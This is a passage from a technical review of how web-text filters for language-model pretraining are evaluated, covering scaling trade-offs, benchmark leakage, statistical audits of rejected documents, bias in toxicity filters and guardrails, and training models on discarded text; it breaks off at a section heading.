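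This is consistent with the ablation runs that favour filtering, because those runs don't measure the harm from having less text. Here that harm affects the results, because the models had to repeat their data. A run of 10 billion tokens goes through the unfiltered pool about 15 times but through the RefinedWeb version about 115 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. The strictest filter left so little text that its poor result might have been due to the small sample, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that test with 100 million tokens of DCLM's filtered text. The unfiltered pool still gave better results.

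The team also added deliberately bad documents to the pool, including extra web pages with their words in random order. These shuffled pages hurt the 15-million-parameter model in every amount tested. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without them, except when they outnumbered the original pool by eight to one. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can still learn from a shuffled page which words tend to occur together. To test whether a model can learn well from rejected pages alone, developers train on them directly.

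To estimate when this would matter for real training runs, the team increased the pool to 10 billion tokens and the largest model to 7 billion parameters. They compared the unfiltered pool only with the RefinedWeb version. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. The team then fitted two scaling laws, one with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and one with four passes through the data. Both predict that a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ FLOPs.

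That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs that Mohri and colleagues give as the best estimate for current frontier models, although they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The figure is also a long extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest one they tested. The experiments used only dense models (in which every parameter is active for every token), without fine-tuning. The small samples probably contained far fewer duplicates than all of Common Crawl, and the pages date from before 2023, when little web text was AI-generated. For small pools, the crossover comes at much lower compute, so a developer working in a language with little web text might reach it with an ordinary budget.

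### False text is a different problem from junk

Random junk may be easy for a large model to set aside, but false statements that look like good text are not. Mohri and colleagues give a simple model of when a filter helps with a factual question. Let *p* be the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, counting the examples most similar to the question more heavily. Let *t* be the share of right examples that the filter keeps, and *f* the share of wrong ones it keeps. Filtering then increases the log-probability of the right answer by

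−log(*p* + (1 − *p*) *f*/*t*).

The gain is positive only if the filter keeps right examples at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose it keeps right examples at twice the rate of wrong ones, so that *f*/*t* is 0.5. The gain is then 0.29 (using natural logarithms) if half of the relevant examples are right before filtering, but only 0.025 if 95% are.

As a rough check, the team asked GPT-5 mini whether web pages that matched keywords from MMLU questions supported or refuted the correct answers. In all four subjects they report, supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by more than ten to one. Widespread falsehood is therefore unlikely in those subjects, but the check is weak evidence about rare topics, which someone planting false pages would probably target. The experiments measured only how well models predict text and answer questions, so they are not evidence against filters with other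 purposes, such as removing personal information.

### The case for filtering at today's budgets

Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, and the results from Mizrahi and colleagues support this. They estimate that a model trained on unfiltered data needs 4.7 times as much compute to match one trained on data that BETR selected. Part of BETR's advantage comes from selecting text that resembles the tests. A fairer comparison for ordinary filters uses DCLM's quality classifier, on models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

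| Data | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 63.3 | 54.6 | 25.6 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| BETR, aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 63.1 | 25.0 |
| BETR, aimed at these ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 62.6 | 26.0 |

DCLM's classifier raises the average score by 1.5 points, but more than half of this gain comes from MMLU, and scores on four of the ten benchmarks fall slightly. At this scale, a developer who cares about exam-style knowledge has good reason to filter, but one who cares about the skills measured by the other benchmarks gains much less.

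"No filter" also means different things in these two papers. The pool in the table had already gone through the RefinedWeb rules, which removed 87% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample. Their unfiltered pool is nearly raw web text, most of it not in English. The table is therefore evidence for adding a quality classifier after the rules, not for the rules themselves.

The models in the table were each trained with about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly 8,000 times less than a frontier model. The case for filtering data for frontier models therefore also depends on extrapolation, although over a much smaller range than the prediction for 10³⁰ FLOPs. The safest conclusion is that some filtering still helps at current compute budgets, but that thresholds chosen with very small models are probably too strict.

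### Benchmarks can reward a filter for the wrong reason

Some quality classifiers learn to tell a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. Stricter filtering with such a classifier can raise benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting the reference text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports a test of developers' frequent assumption that the filtered data resembles the reference set and that benchmark scores improve for this reason. The test used models of 350 million parameters, several reference sets and many levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the ARC-Easy benchmark, but the models' loss on the reference text usually fell at first and then rose again. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters made models worse at predicting the reference text than no filter did. The exception was a classifier that used ARC-Easy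 itself as the reference set, for which both measures kept improving.

The explanation lies in what such a classifier estimates. If it is perfect and has seen equal numbers of documents from both sources, its score for a document *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose encyclopaedia-style pages make up 20% of both. They score 0.5. Worked exam answers make up only 2% of the reference set but 0.1% of the web, so they score 0.95. A strict filter keeps the exam answers and drops the encyclopaedia-style pages, even though the reference set contains ten times as many of the latter. (The categories and percentages are invented.)

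The experiments fit this account. When the researchers divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score, stricter filtering kept improving the models' predictions on the top tenth and made them sharply worse on the bottom tenth. The top tenths were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. In another comparison, a sampling method designed to match the whole of a general reference set led to better predictions on that set but lower benchmark accuracy than the classifier did.

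So the classifier is useful, but not for the reason its developers might give. Benchmark scores from an ablation run would not show this on their own, but also measuring loss on held-out reference text would, with almost no extra compute because the models are already trained.

The choice of benchmarks can also make a filter look more generally useful than it is. The version of BETR aimed at ten standard benchmarks came first on those ten, but on 39 others it scored 44.2, behind DCLM's classifier (46.3) and the version aimed at those 39 (46.4). Mizrahi and colleagues argue that developers who keep adjusting a filter until familiar benchmarks improve are also fitting it to those benchmarks, only more slowly. A set of tests held back until the filter is final would guard against this.

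In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such specialisation in a family of French and English models. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents for accuracy, clarity, grammar and similar qualities, rather than educational value, and trained a smaller classifier on the labels. In ablation runs with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, models trained on the top 10% of English pages by this measure did about as well on five benchmarks as models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The full-size models scored below most others of similar size on benchmarks, but a language model acting as judge tended to prefer the text they wrote. Which filter is better therefore depends on whether a developer trusts the benchmarks or the judge. Even then, this comparison cannot settle the question, because the full-size models differed from their competitors in much more than the filter.

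### Leaked test questions

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on ordinary web pages. If a filter favours those pages, the model may memorise the answers, and the filter will seem to have improved the model's ability when it has not. Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers tend to rank leaked benchmark items very highly. This is unsurprising, because many of these classifiers select for text like a clear question followed by a correct answer.

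If a filter keeps 10% of a pool and passes every leaked test item, those items become ten times as common in the filtered text. If an ablation then trains one model on each version, using equal numbers of tokens, the filtered model is trained on about ten times as many test answers. Running more seeds would not help, because the filtered model has this advantage in every run.

The effect of this on scores in practice is less clear. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained some of their models on data mixes that contained benchmark test sets. Even when test sets made up as much as 75% of the mix, the models only moderately outperformed other open models. When Mizrahi and colleagues filtered one of their pools to remove pages that shared long word sequences with the test questions, BETR's average score fell only from 62.5 to 62.3. Test questions copied word for word therefore explain little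 of BETR's advantage in that experiment. This matching cannot find rephrased questions, so the team did not attempt it on Nemotron-CC, which contains 1.9 trillion tokens of model-generated text, much of it rewritten web pages.

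## What does reading the discarded documents show?

Reading some of the documents a filter rejected and comparing them with the developer's criteria is the direct way to find out whether the filter should have kept any of them. Benchmark scores do not provide this information.

Reading kept documents shows how many unwanted ones got through the filter, but however large the sample, it cannot replace reading discarded documents, because the kept text contains none of the good documents that the filter rejected. Suppose two filters each keep 100,000 documents, of which 90,000 meet the criteria. The first started from a pool with 100,000 good documents and the second from a pool with 900,000. Samples of what they kept look equally good, although the first filter lost 10% of the good documents and the second lost 90%.

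### Storing the rejects

Developers can make this check only if they have saved the rejected documents. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on text in 35 European languages. The filtering pipeline excluded documents with a quality score below 0.8, and the datasheet says that "the original raw data was not kept". Much of the text came from public sources and the filtering software is open, so someone could download those sources again and rerun the filters, but that is far more work than reading a saved sample.

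Other developers have published the text from before filtering. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb's approach to more than 1,000 languages, comes with an unfiltered version. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) released *MADLAD-400*, a Google dataset in 419 languages, in both a "noisy" version with 7.8 billion documents and a "clean" one with 4.0 billion. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did the same for C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Their least filtered version has 1.1 billion documents and takes up 2.3 terabytes compressed.

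At that size, a million rejected documents would need only about 2 gigabytes, so a developer who cannot store everything can still save a random sample, as long as the pipeline draws it before deleting the rest. Saving each document's score, source, language and the step that removed it also helps.

### How many rejects to read

Suppose a filter has wrongly removed some kind of document, and these documents make up a share *p* of all rejects. A randomly chosen reject is unaffected with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* random rejects are all unaffected is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected document, this must be 0.05 or less, which gives

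*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Share of rejects affected | Documents to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At one minute per document, reading 299 documents takes about five hours and reading 2,995 takes about 50. Finding rarer errors this way soon takes too long, even though they can involve a lot of text. The rule-based steps in Olmo 3's pipeline removed about 214 billion documents, and 0.1% of those is 214 million.

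The formula also gives an upper bound on the share of false rejections when a sample contains none. For *n* randomly chosen rejects, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. If a developer reads 299 rejects and finds no false rejections, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all rejects were wrongly discarded.

Both uses assume that the reader recognises every affected document. If the reader notices only half of them, *p* is effectively halved, and finding a 1% problem takes 598 documents. Estimating how common a problem is takes more reading than finding one example. If 5% of the rejects are false rejections, a sample of 299 estimates that share only to within about 2.5 percentage points.

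### Sampling by score, source, language or subject

A uniform sample gives every reject the same chance of selection. It needs no weighting and can turn up problems that nobody expected, but it contains few documents from any small group. If one language made up 0.1% of all rejects, and the filter was wrong to remove half of those documents, the wrongly removed documents would be 0.05% of all rejects. A uniform sample would need 5,990 documents for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A random sample of five rejects from that language alone would have a 97% chance.

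Auditors can therefore divide the rejects into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately.

| Sampling method | Errors it finds efficiently | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Common errors of any kind | Few documents from small groups |
| By score band | Borderline documents just below the threshold | Can miss good documents with very low scores if the lowest band gets little reading |
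| By source | Rules that remove most of a website or collection | Misses errors spread thinly over many sites |
| By language | Failures in small languages | Needs readers of each language and reliable language labels |
| By subject | Bias against a topic | Depends on another classifier to assign subjects |

Auditors can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where documents are most likely to be misjudged, but they also need to read some of the lowest-scoring documents, because systematic bias can push a good document's score far below the threshold. If they already suspect a problem with a particular subject, they can sample it more heavily, as they would when looking for tampering.

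For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), researchers screened scientific papers with a language model and used its confidence in each rejection to decide how many of the rejected papers to read. After a second round of screening, 2,343 papers remained that the model had rejected with medium or high confidence. The researchers read 90 of the high-confidence rejections, found none relevant and accepted the rest. Of 60 medium-confidence rejections, they flagged nine for a closer look. None was relevant, but the researchers still reviewed all the remaining medium-confidence rejections. Focusing on that group was a sensible use of their time, although finding no relevant papers among 90 rules out only an error rate above about 3.3% among the high-confidence rejections.

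A stratified sample does not have the same make-up as the rejects, so the results need reweighting. Let *W*ₕ be stratum *h*'s share of all rejects, *n*ₕ the number of documents read from it, and *p*ₕ the share of those that are false rejections. The estimate for all rejects is

*p* = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ,

and its standard error is approximately

√(Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ).

FineWeb-Edu's published totals give realistic weights. Its classifier rejected 13.7 trillion tokens, of which about 30% scored 2, just below the threshold, and 70% scored 0 or 1. These are shares of tokens, and an audit of documents would use shares of documents instead. Suppose human annotators read 300 documents from each of these two score bands.

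| Score | Share of rejects | Documents read | False rejections (invented) | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 300 | 45 (15%) | 4.5 points |
| 0 or 1 | 70% | 300 | 3 (1%) | 0.7 points |

An estimated 5.2% of the rejected documents were false rejections, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Dividing the 48 false rejections found by the 600 documents read would give 8%, which is too high because half of those documents came from a band that holds only 30% of the rejects and where false rejections are more common. A uniform sample would need about 900 documents to be as precise.

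Weighting can change an audit's result a great deal. In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers audited 205 corpora, each in one language or language pair, from five web datasets. They read up to 100 lines from each corpus. For mC4, a multilingual version of C4, 72% of lines were acceptable when every language counted equally, but 93% were when languages were weighted by size. Neither figure holds for the whole of mC4, because the team chose mostly small languages and did not sample the others, and reweighting cannot correct for strata that had no chance of being sampled.

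That audit found 15 corpora with no correct lines, and non-speakers could spot many of the problems using dictionaries and web searches. But the volunteers read only published text, so they could not tell whether the language classifiers had also discarded good text in those languages.

### What C4's blocklist removed

C4's developers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, to remove offensive text. Dodge and colleagues recreated C4 without this step so they could examine the documents it had removed. This is one of the earliest detailed audits of rejected pretraining text. The filter is a rule, but the same methods apply to a classifier.

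They first used an algorithm to sort 100,000 random rejects into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The list therefore removed a lot of text unrelated to sex, though the remaining 69% is not a false rejection rate, since a document in a political cluster can still be hateful.

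The team then found that, among documents mentioning identities, the list was most likely to remove those mentioning sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. The small sample makes these percentages imprecise, but the documents they count were real false rejections.

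Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain. By these figures, documents in African American English make up only about 0.6% of everything the list removed. Someone reading 300 random rejects would see about two, too few to notice the pattern. To find it, the team had to label all the documents automatically and compare removal rates.

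Based on the sizes of the two versions, the list also tended to remove longer documents. It removed about 30 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens, so a removed document was on average more than three times as long as a kept one. This is likely because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

### An audit of four toxicity filters and three guardrail models

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this kind of audit to newer filters and to guardrail models, which check a deployed language model's prompts and answers for unsafe content. They started with 102,727 English documents from a Common Crawl snapshot, after removing those with very few or very short sentences. From these they extracted sentences that mention a person's gender or regional origin. For named people, they looked up gender and origin in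 the public database Wikidata.

The four filters came from approaches that developers have documented and used, which *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) had catalogued in a survey of 55 papers and technical reports:

- Hatebase, a list of slurs
- the Shutterstock list of mostly sexual words, which C4's developers used
- a small fastText classifier for toxic text from Dolma, an open pretraining dataset
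- HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, a safety classifier built on a Mistral model. All three have around 8 billion parameters.

A total of 72,659 sentences were flagged by at least one filter. The table shows the percentage of these that each system flagged in some of the groups. It omits HateBERT because its rates were below 0.5% in all of the groups shown.

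| Sentences mentioning | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
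| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But Hatebase and Dolma flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

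These rates are harder to interpret than the removal rates for C4, because their denominator leaves out every sentence that no filter flagged. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B. A word list flags 50 sentences in each group, and a classifier flags another 50 in group B only. The word list flagged 5% of each group's sentences. But among sentences that at least one filter flagged, its rate is 100% for group A (50 of 50) and 50% for group B (50 of 100). Some of the differences in the table could arise this way. Comparing how much text about each group a filter removes would require dividing by all the sentences that mention the group.

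Nearly all of the Central America sentences contain a word from the sexual vocabulary list, and two of the guardrails flagged more than 95% of them. The filters may be reacting to the region, or the sentences may come largely from adult advertising that repeats the same text. Reading a sample from different websites would help distinguish these explanations.

The team also measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Of the filters, the Shutterstock list agreed best with the guardrails, with values of 0.25 for Llama Guard and 0.50 for each of the other two. The other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. (The paper says it calculated kappa on 308,308 sentences in total, about 21,600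 fewer than the sum of its flagged and unflagged sets.)

The guardrails can suggest what the filters missed among sentences that no filter had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 unflagged sentences as unsafe. About two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of these filters is meant to detect, so these misses are not errors by the filters' own criteria. MD-Judge placed 2,948 sentences in its category for toxic content and harmful representation, which three of the filters do target. These sentences are more relevant and would be a good place to start reading, though MD-Judge may be wrong about some of them.

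### Which flagged sentences would human annotators keep?

Stranisci and colleagues then had two linguistics students label 500 sentences. The students weighed the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, decided whether to remove it, and could explain why. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged.

The 88.5% figure may not hold for everything these filters flag, because the team deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are probably less clear-cut. As an invented example, suppose human annotators would keep 95% of flagged sentences on which the systems disagree and 40% of those on which they agree. If disagreements make up 90% of the sample, the annotators keep 89.5% of it. If disagreements make up only 60% of all flagged sentences, the annotators would keep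 73% of them. Reweighting the real result would require knowing how common each pattern of agreement is among all flagged sentences.

The labels are also uncertain. The two students agreed on 85% of sentences, but they kept most of them, so much of that agreement could have come from chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46. Their explanations show that some decisions were close. One annotator wanted to remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers, but an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad was among the sentences to keep because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. Stranisci and colleagues accept that two annotators cannot represent the range of views on what is harmful, and they treat the result as a first pass.

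The reasons for keeping sentences are more useful to a developer than the overall percentage. The most common reason was practical information, given for 76 sentences, followed by political viewpoints, given for 54. One sentence kept for its practical information describes how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it. Dolma's classifier had flagged that sentence as toxic. A developer who finds several such cases can check how the classifier treats medical text in general.

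### MADLAD-400: 20 documents per language

Kudugunta and colleagues show that reading a few documents per language can help a lot when a dataset has serious problems. Before releasing MADLAD-400, two team members inspected 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak. They kept a language if its text looked plausible, noted any noise a filter might remove, and marked hopeless cases for deletion. When they did not recognise a language, they searched the web for a few sentences and looked for clues on the website.

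The team dropped 79 languages. In 141 languages, a significant part of the text came from the Bible. Text in some South and Southeast Asian scripts had badly encoded characters, which the team repaired. The Chinese text contained so much pornography that a new list of banned strings removed 17% of its documents and 56% of its file size.

Reading 20 documents gives a 95% chance of seeing a problem only if it affects at least 14% of a language's documents. That was enough for the team's main decision, whether each language was mostly usable, but it would not reveal a filter that wrongly removed 2% of documents. Most of the text they read had also already passed the earlier filters.

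The MADLAD-400 team did inspect rejected text when it collected translated sentence pairs for its translation models. It tried word lists to catch toxic language that appears on only one side of a translation. In 40 languages, the lists flagged more than 3% of the documents. The team found that much of what they removed in Chinese and Korean was pornography, but in most of the other languages they matched harmless words spelled like toxic ones. In several languages, including Indonesian, Urdu and Persian, they matched words in translations of the Qur'an, such as those for "mercy" and "purity". The team concluded that the lists were unusable for most languages. It could not have learned this from the share of text removed, because the same lists worked as intended in some languages and failed in others.

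*FineWeb2* describes a similar correction. To remove text in the wrong language from about a third of its corpora, the developers required each document to contain at least one word from a list of words typical of the language. They noticed that this rule was too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins, so they restored rejected documents whose web address indicated the right language.

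### Which words set rejected text apart?

Reading shows whether individual rejections were right, and software can help reviewers choose which documents to read by comparing the vocabulary of all the kept and rejected documents. Ranking words by the ratio of their frequency in rejected documents to their frequency in kept ones works badly, because a word that appears in three rejected documents and no kept ones has an infinite ratio. The log-odds method with a Dirichlet prior avoids this by adding imaginary documents with typical word frequencies to both groups.

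Let *r* be the number of rejected documents that contain a word, out of *R*, and *k* the number of kept documents that contain it, out of *K*. Add *a* imaginary documents to each group, and let *b* of these contain the word, in line with its overall frequency. The difference in log-odds is

δ = ln[(*r* + *b*) / (*R* + *a* − *r* − *b*)] − ln[(*k* + *b*) / (*K* + *a* − *k* − *b*)].

Dividing δ by its approximate standard error, √(1/(*r* + *b*) + 1/(*k* + *b*)), gives a *z*-score, which is large only if the difference is both big and well supported.

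Suppose there are 10,000 documents in each group and *a* is 1,000. The word "clinic" appears in 300 rejected and 100 kept documents, so its overall frequency is 2% and *b* is 20. Its *z*-score is 9.3. A misspelling that appears in three rejected documents and no kept ones has a *z*-score of only 1.2. An auditor would therefore start with rejected documents that contain "clinic".

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) applied this method to a filter for fine-tuning data. The filter had removed 20% of the 939,343 training examples in Tulu 3, choosing those whose effect on a model was most like that of unsafe answers. The share removed from each part of the collection ranged from 8% for one mathematics set to 41% for one safety set. A comparison across the whole collection would mostly have picked up the vocabulary of the heavily filtered parts, so the paper compared words only within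 each part.

In the mathematics set, the words most typical of removed examples came from Python error messages. The filter removed examples containing such an error at 1.7 times the usual rate for that set. Few people would think to look for this in a safety filter. Reddy and colleagues found no clear pattern in many other parts of the collection, and they describe the patterns they did find as only suggestive. Comparing words cannot show whether the removals were mistakes, and it would miss random errors because they leave no distinctive words.

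### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A manual audit describes one version of a dataset, so developers have to repeat it after each new crawl or filter change. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, tried to make audits reusable. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5 tools to count, search and sample the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. They asked it to find systematic defects, without hinting at what these might be. For each finding, the model had to write a simple rule that selects the affected documents. It could read at most 300 documents per run.

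Three runs, at $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven different rules. The largest problem was a network of machine-generated pages on free hosting services, which made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. These pages had high language scores and few near-duplicates. Stricter limits on both, plus a requirement that three other language identifiers agree that the text is Slovak, would still have let 87% of them through.

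A native speaker then labelled documents from each rule without knowing which rule had selected them. The labeller judged 53% to 100% of the documents from six of the rules defective, compared with 8% of a random sample. For the seventh rule, which was supposed to find machine-translated pages, the figure was 7%, so most of its detections were false alarms. The evidence is limited to 12 to 21 labels per rule from one person, who clarified the criteria partway through.

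The researchers also gave the same model 300 documents chosen in other ways, without the search tools. They counted a rule as validated if it had at least five labelled documents and at least half of them were defective.

| How the documents were chosen | Validated rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 2 | $1.22 |
| Low language score | 4 | $1.03 |
| Disagreement between language identifiers | 2 | $1.16 |
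| Many near-duplicates | 2 | $1.06 |
| By the model itself (three runs) | 2, 3 and 3 | $2.21–2.84 |

Sampling by score did best here, although each of the other methods had only one run. Uniform sampling easily found the machine-generated pages, because 300 random documents contain about 16 of them. It did not find the adult spam that the model found with its tools. Each rule for that spam matches only 0.2% to 0.4% of documents, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one match per rule, too few to suggest a pattern.

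The main advantage of the more expensive runs is that each rule comes with an exact count and becomes a test for later versions of the dataset. Together, the tests run on all 26.5 million documents in under a second, because the rules use only data that the pipeline has already computed. Having the same model classify every document would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. But the tests catch only known patterns, and their alarm levels suit the whole dataset, so normal variation in a single crawl sets off all seven.

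Šuppa and colleagues audited only text that FineWeb2 had kept, so their tests detect unwanted documents that got through but not documents that were wrongly removed. Since FineWeb2's unfiltered version is public, the same approach could also work on the discarded text. For example, a test could flag a new version of a filter that removes twice as many pages from hospital websites as the old one did.

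## What does training on discarded data show?

Developers can train a model on the data a filter discarded to find out what a model would have learned from it. Reading the discarded data only shows whether the filter followed the developer's criteria. The two checks can give different results, because a model may still learn something useful from a messy page that human annotators would reject.

### Kept, rejected and random text

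The full experiment trains models that differ only in where their text comes from:

1. Remove duplicates from a pool of documents.
2. Run the filter and separate the kept documents from the rejected ones.
3. Draw the same number of tokens at random from the kept documents, the rejected documents and the whole pool.
4. Train a model on each sample, as in other ablation runs, and repeat with new seeds.
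5. Compare the models on each capability separately.

If the model trained on discarded text does better at some task than the one trained on randomly chosen text, the filter is removing text that helps with that task, even if filtering raises the average score.

The most informative comparison depends on how much the filter removes. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rejected 92% of FineWeb, so a random sample of FineWeb is already 92% rejected text. If a filter removes only 5%, the kept and random samples are almost identical, and only a model trained on the rejects can give a clear result.

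*QuRating* (2024) comes close to this design. Its quality classifier rated 260 billion tokens on writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and the expertise a reader needs. The researchers then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each, using the highest-rated text, the lowest-rated text or a random sample. The table gives average scores on ten tasks.

| Training text | Reading comprehension | Commonsense | World knowledge | All ten tasks |
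|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.9 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| Highest educational value | 54.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
| Most facts and trivia | 54.3 | 51.7 | 15.5 | 45.8 |
| Most expertise required | 52.8 | 48.7 | 14.3 | 43.9 |

Choosing text with many facts raised the average score by 0.9 points but lowered commonsense scores by 3.3. Text rated low on facts or expertise improved results on all three commonsense tasks, but a developer who looked only at averages would have dismissed it, because none of the four kinds of lowest-rated text meaningfully improved the average.

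### Other differences between kept and rejected text

Kept and rejected documents differ in more than quality, and some of the other differences can change the result on their own.

A strict filter may keep less text than a training run needs, so the model trained on kept text repeats documents while the model trained on discarded text does not. To avoid repetition in both runs, the pool needs at least *T* divided by the smaller of *r* and 1 − *r*, where *T* is the number of tokens each run uses and *r* is the share of the pool the filter keeps. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps 8%, so runs of 28 billion tokens would need a pool of at least 350 billion tokens.

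Duplicates cause repetition that is harder to see. *Primus* (2025) deduplicated 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, which left 0.23 billion. Further training on the deduplicated text gave a significantly better model than training on 0.23 billion tokens drawn from the text before deduplication. A filter that happens to remove pages with many copies can therefore seem better at selecting quality text than it is. For this reason, *FineWeb2* deduplicated before testing any filters, although deduplication usually comes last because it takes so much computation.

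Training sets with the same number of tokens can also contain different numbers of documents. If rejected documents are half as long as accepted ones, the model trained on them is given twice as many documents but fewer long passages. Researchers can control for this by sorting documents into length bands and drawing the same number of tokens from each band for every model. *CritiQ* (2025), a method for learning quality criteria from human preferences, similarly groups documents by length before an annotator compares them, in case the annotator favours longer or shorter texts.

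Subject matter is the hardest difference to control for, because doing so changes what the comparison tests. *QuRating* kept the proportions of its sources, such as books, code and Wikipedia, the same in every sample. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours education and history over business, entertainment and travel. Matching the subjects of the kept and discarded pages would test whether the classifier picks the better pages about travel, for example. But it wouldn't show whether the classifier removes most travel pages, so developers need the unmatched comparison as well.

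### Who has trained on rejects?

Penedo and colleagues trained on rejected text alone to find out why deduplicating all 96 snapshots together had helped so little. They had started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, which left only about 10% of the text in a 2013 snapshot. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the text they had removed from that snapshot, after deduplicating it separately to 171 billion tokens.

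The model trained on the removed text performed better than the one trained on the kept text. When the FineWeb team looked at the documents, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting in the kept text. They then used the removed text as examples of good text and the kept text as examples of bad text, and looked for statistics that distinguished the two. FineWeb's rules about punctuation and short lines came from this comparison.

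Some work adds rejected material back to the training data. An early version of *FLUX* (2026) discarded whole documents and only matched two outside baselines. The final version applies rules such as C4's blocklist line by line, removing offending lines and keeping the rest of the page. It beat both baselines, but it has six additional rules, so the recovered text may not explain the whole gain. In *RePro* (2025), a language model rewrites web pages, and the rewrites that pass a quality filter join the original pages that passed. A gain from this method would be evidence that rewriting helps, but wouldn't show that the original rejects were useful.

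Other studies compare filtered text only with a random sample or the unfiltered pool. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens selected by a filter did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on randomly selected text. Mohri and colleagues also made this kind of comparison and found that unfiltered pools give better results with enough compute. Such comparisons measure a filter's net effect, which can be positive even if some of the discarded text was valuable.

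Discarded data can also be checked without training a new model. For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, researchers measured how well existing language models predicted the documents removed at each stage. Documents that failed the quality rules were harder to predict than a random sample of 10,000 documents from the final dataset, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the rules worked.

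Being hard to predict is weak evidence that text is bad training data, because text can be hard to predict for good reasons. In *QuRating*, training on the documents that were hardest to predict gave an average score of 43.5 and training on the easiest gave 41.7, both below the 44.9 for a random sample.

### Recovering good text from low-scored web pages

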